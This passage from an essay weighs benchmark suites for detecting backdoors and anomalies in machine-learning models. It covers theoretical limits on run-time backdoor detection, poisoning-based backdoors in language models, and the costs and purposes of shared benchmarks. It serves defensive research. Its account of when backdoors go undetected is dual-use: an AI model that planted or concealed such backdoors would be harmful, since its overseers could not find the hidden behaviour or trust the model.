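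Every efficient detector would have an AUROC of almost exactly 0.5 on a suite made of such backdoors, so the suite could not rank the detectors. A useful suite for model-level detectors has to contain backdoors that at least some of them can find, and its scores are not evidence about backdoors that none of them can find.

The theorem also leaves open whether a detector could recognise a triggered input when one arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this question as a game:

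1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function f.
2. Chance selects the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that gives a different output from f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can use the function's outputs on other inputs to predict what it should output on this one, then repeat the prediction with fresh samples. If most of the predictions disagree with the actual output, the input is suspicious.

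How well this works depends on the VC dimension d of the class of functions, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender's lowest achievable chance of failure is proportional to dε, up to 50%, the failure rate of guessing. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one output in a million, dε is 0.001 and the defender can nearly always detect it. If the backdoor changes one output in a thousand, dε is 1 and the defender may do no better than guessing. Large networks have very high VC dimensions, so the theorem guarantees little for them unless the backdoor changes a tiny fraction of outputs.

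Detection is harder when the defender has limited computing power. Efficient run-time detection is possible for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, but under cryptographic assumptions it is impossible for the class of all circuits of reasonable size. The positive results also require a randomly chosen trigger, and Christiano and colleagues explain that defence is impossible in their game if the attacker can choose it. Real attackers choose their triggers, as with the yellow square and "James Bond", so the results show that run-time detection can be easier in principle, but not that it works in practice.

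Most backdoors in current suites come from poisoned data, and the negative theorems may not cover these backdoors. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors whose rule reaches the model only through the labels of its training examples. Training that plants such a rule is a way of learning it, so a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used could repeat the training and recover the rule. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a learnable rule became easier to recover as the attack became more successful, while a rule that was too hard to learn could be neither planted nor recovered.

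Kaneko's result is about recovering the rule and assumes that the defender already has examples of triggered inputs, so it doesn't show that anyone can detect a backdoor without them. But it suggests that suites built from poisoned labels leave out the backdoors that theory predicts will cause the most trouble.

### Premise 4: whether the gain is worth the cost

Researchers could avoid most of the computing needed for a comparison if they could copy baseline results from a shared public list. Testing one new method on the datasets, networks, attacks and poisoning rates that Abad and colleagues used takes up to 252 runs, including those on unpoisoned networks. At the average speed of their experiments, this takes about 15 days. Rerunning five baselines, about as many as a typical paper includes, adds 77 days.

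Researchers would have to trust the list, and someone would have to maintain it. Abad and colleagues recognise that their proposal depends on the research community agreeing that it is necessary. Maintenance is also hard to secure. When Jenner and his co-authors wrote their post in 2024, Redwood Research had published its measurement tampering benchmark but had no concrete plans for follow-up work. Cupbearer, the library by Jenner and his co-authors, has since become less active. Everyone who uses the list benefits, but the maintenance falls to a few people, so a list can be worth maintaining overall and still have no one willing to do it.

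A common benchmark may also lead researchers to neglect methods that don't fit its interface and anomalies it doesn't include. Wu and colleagues argue that competition among benchmarks is good for the field, and such competition would reduce this danger. But if half of all new detectors are tested on one benchmark and half on another, scores from the two halves won't be comparable. A small set of tasks that every benchmark includes would preserve some comparability without forcing everyone to study the same anomalies.

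Some users would do better with a test built for one application. Abad and colleagues note that specialised defences are often more reliable in industry and that very general ones can be less effective. Of the 160 defences they classified by data type in their survey, 140 work on only one type, such as images or text. Jenner and his co-authors also think it plausible that work on specific applications would be better overall, because real cases often provide extra information that a generic detector ignores. They still favour starting with generic methods, which can at least serve as baselines for specialised ones.

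A company that wants to protect one model from one kind of failure can use a shared benchmark suite to choose a few promising detectors, then test them on its own model and inputs. The suite then only has to exclude poor detectors reliably, which is much easier than ranking the good ones correctly.

Building a common suite now may also be premature. Elsewhere in his notes, Jenner worries that it may be too early for empirical work on mechanistic anomaly detection, including his own, because future AI systems might do much of it faster and people might not need it to use the first such systems safely. But he also argues that conceptual research is hard to do without some experiments, and he doesn't trust his forecasts of which work AI will automate early. Given this uncertainty, a suite with reliable labels seems one of the better projects to work on, because automated researchers would also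 need a way to check their detectors.

### Disagreements about facts and about purpose

Several of these disputes are factual, and evidence could help resolve them. To learn whether planted anomalies are good stand-ins for those that arise in ordinary training, researchers could run the same detectors on both and compare the rankings. Testing detectors on control models with equally narrow but harmless fine-tuning would show how much the traces of fine-tuning help them. Records of computing time and maintenance would show whether a shared list saves more work than it creates.

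Other disputes are about what a detector is for. People can help examine one crucial decision, but they can't help screen millions of inputs. A user who expects occasional accidents rather than a determined attacker may prefer an average weighted by how often each kind of accident occurs to a worst-case score. Jenner and his co-authors point out that research on backdoors and research on catastrophic AI failures have different standards of success, but they are unsure how much this matters in practice. Experiments can't determine which aim to choose, so the organisers of a benchmark suite have to state which one its scores are meant to serve.

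The choice between general and specialised tests depends partly on how much accuracy a general detector loses on a particular application, which is a matter of fact. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how many applications the user has to cover and whether they know in advance what kind of failure to expect.
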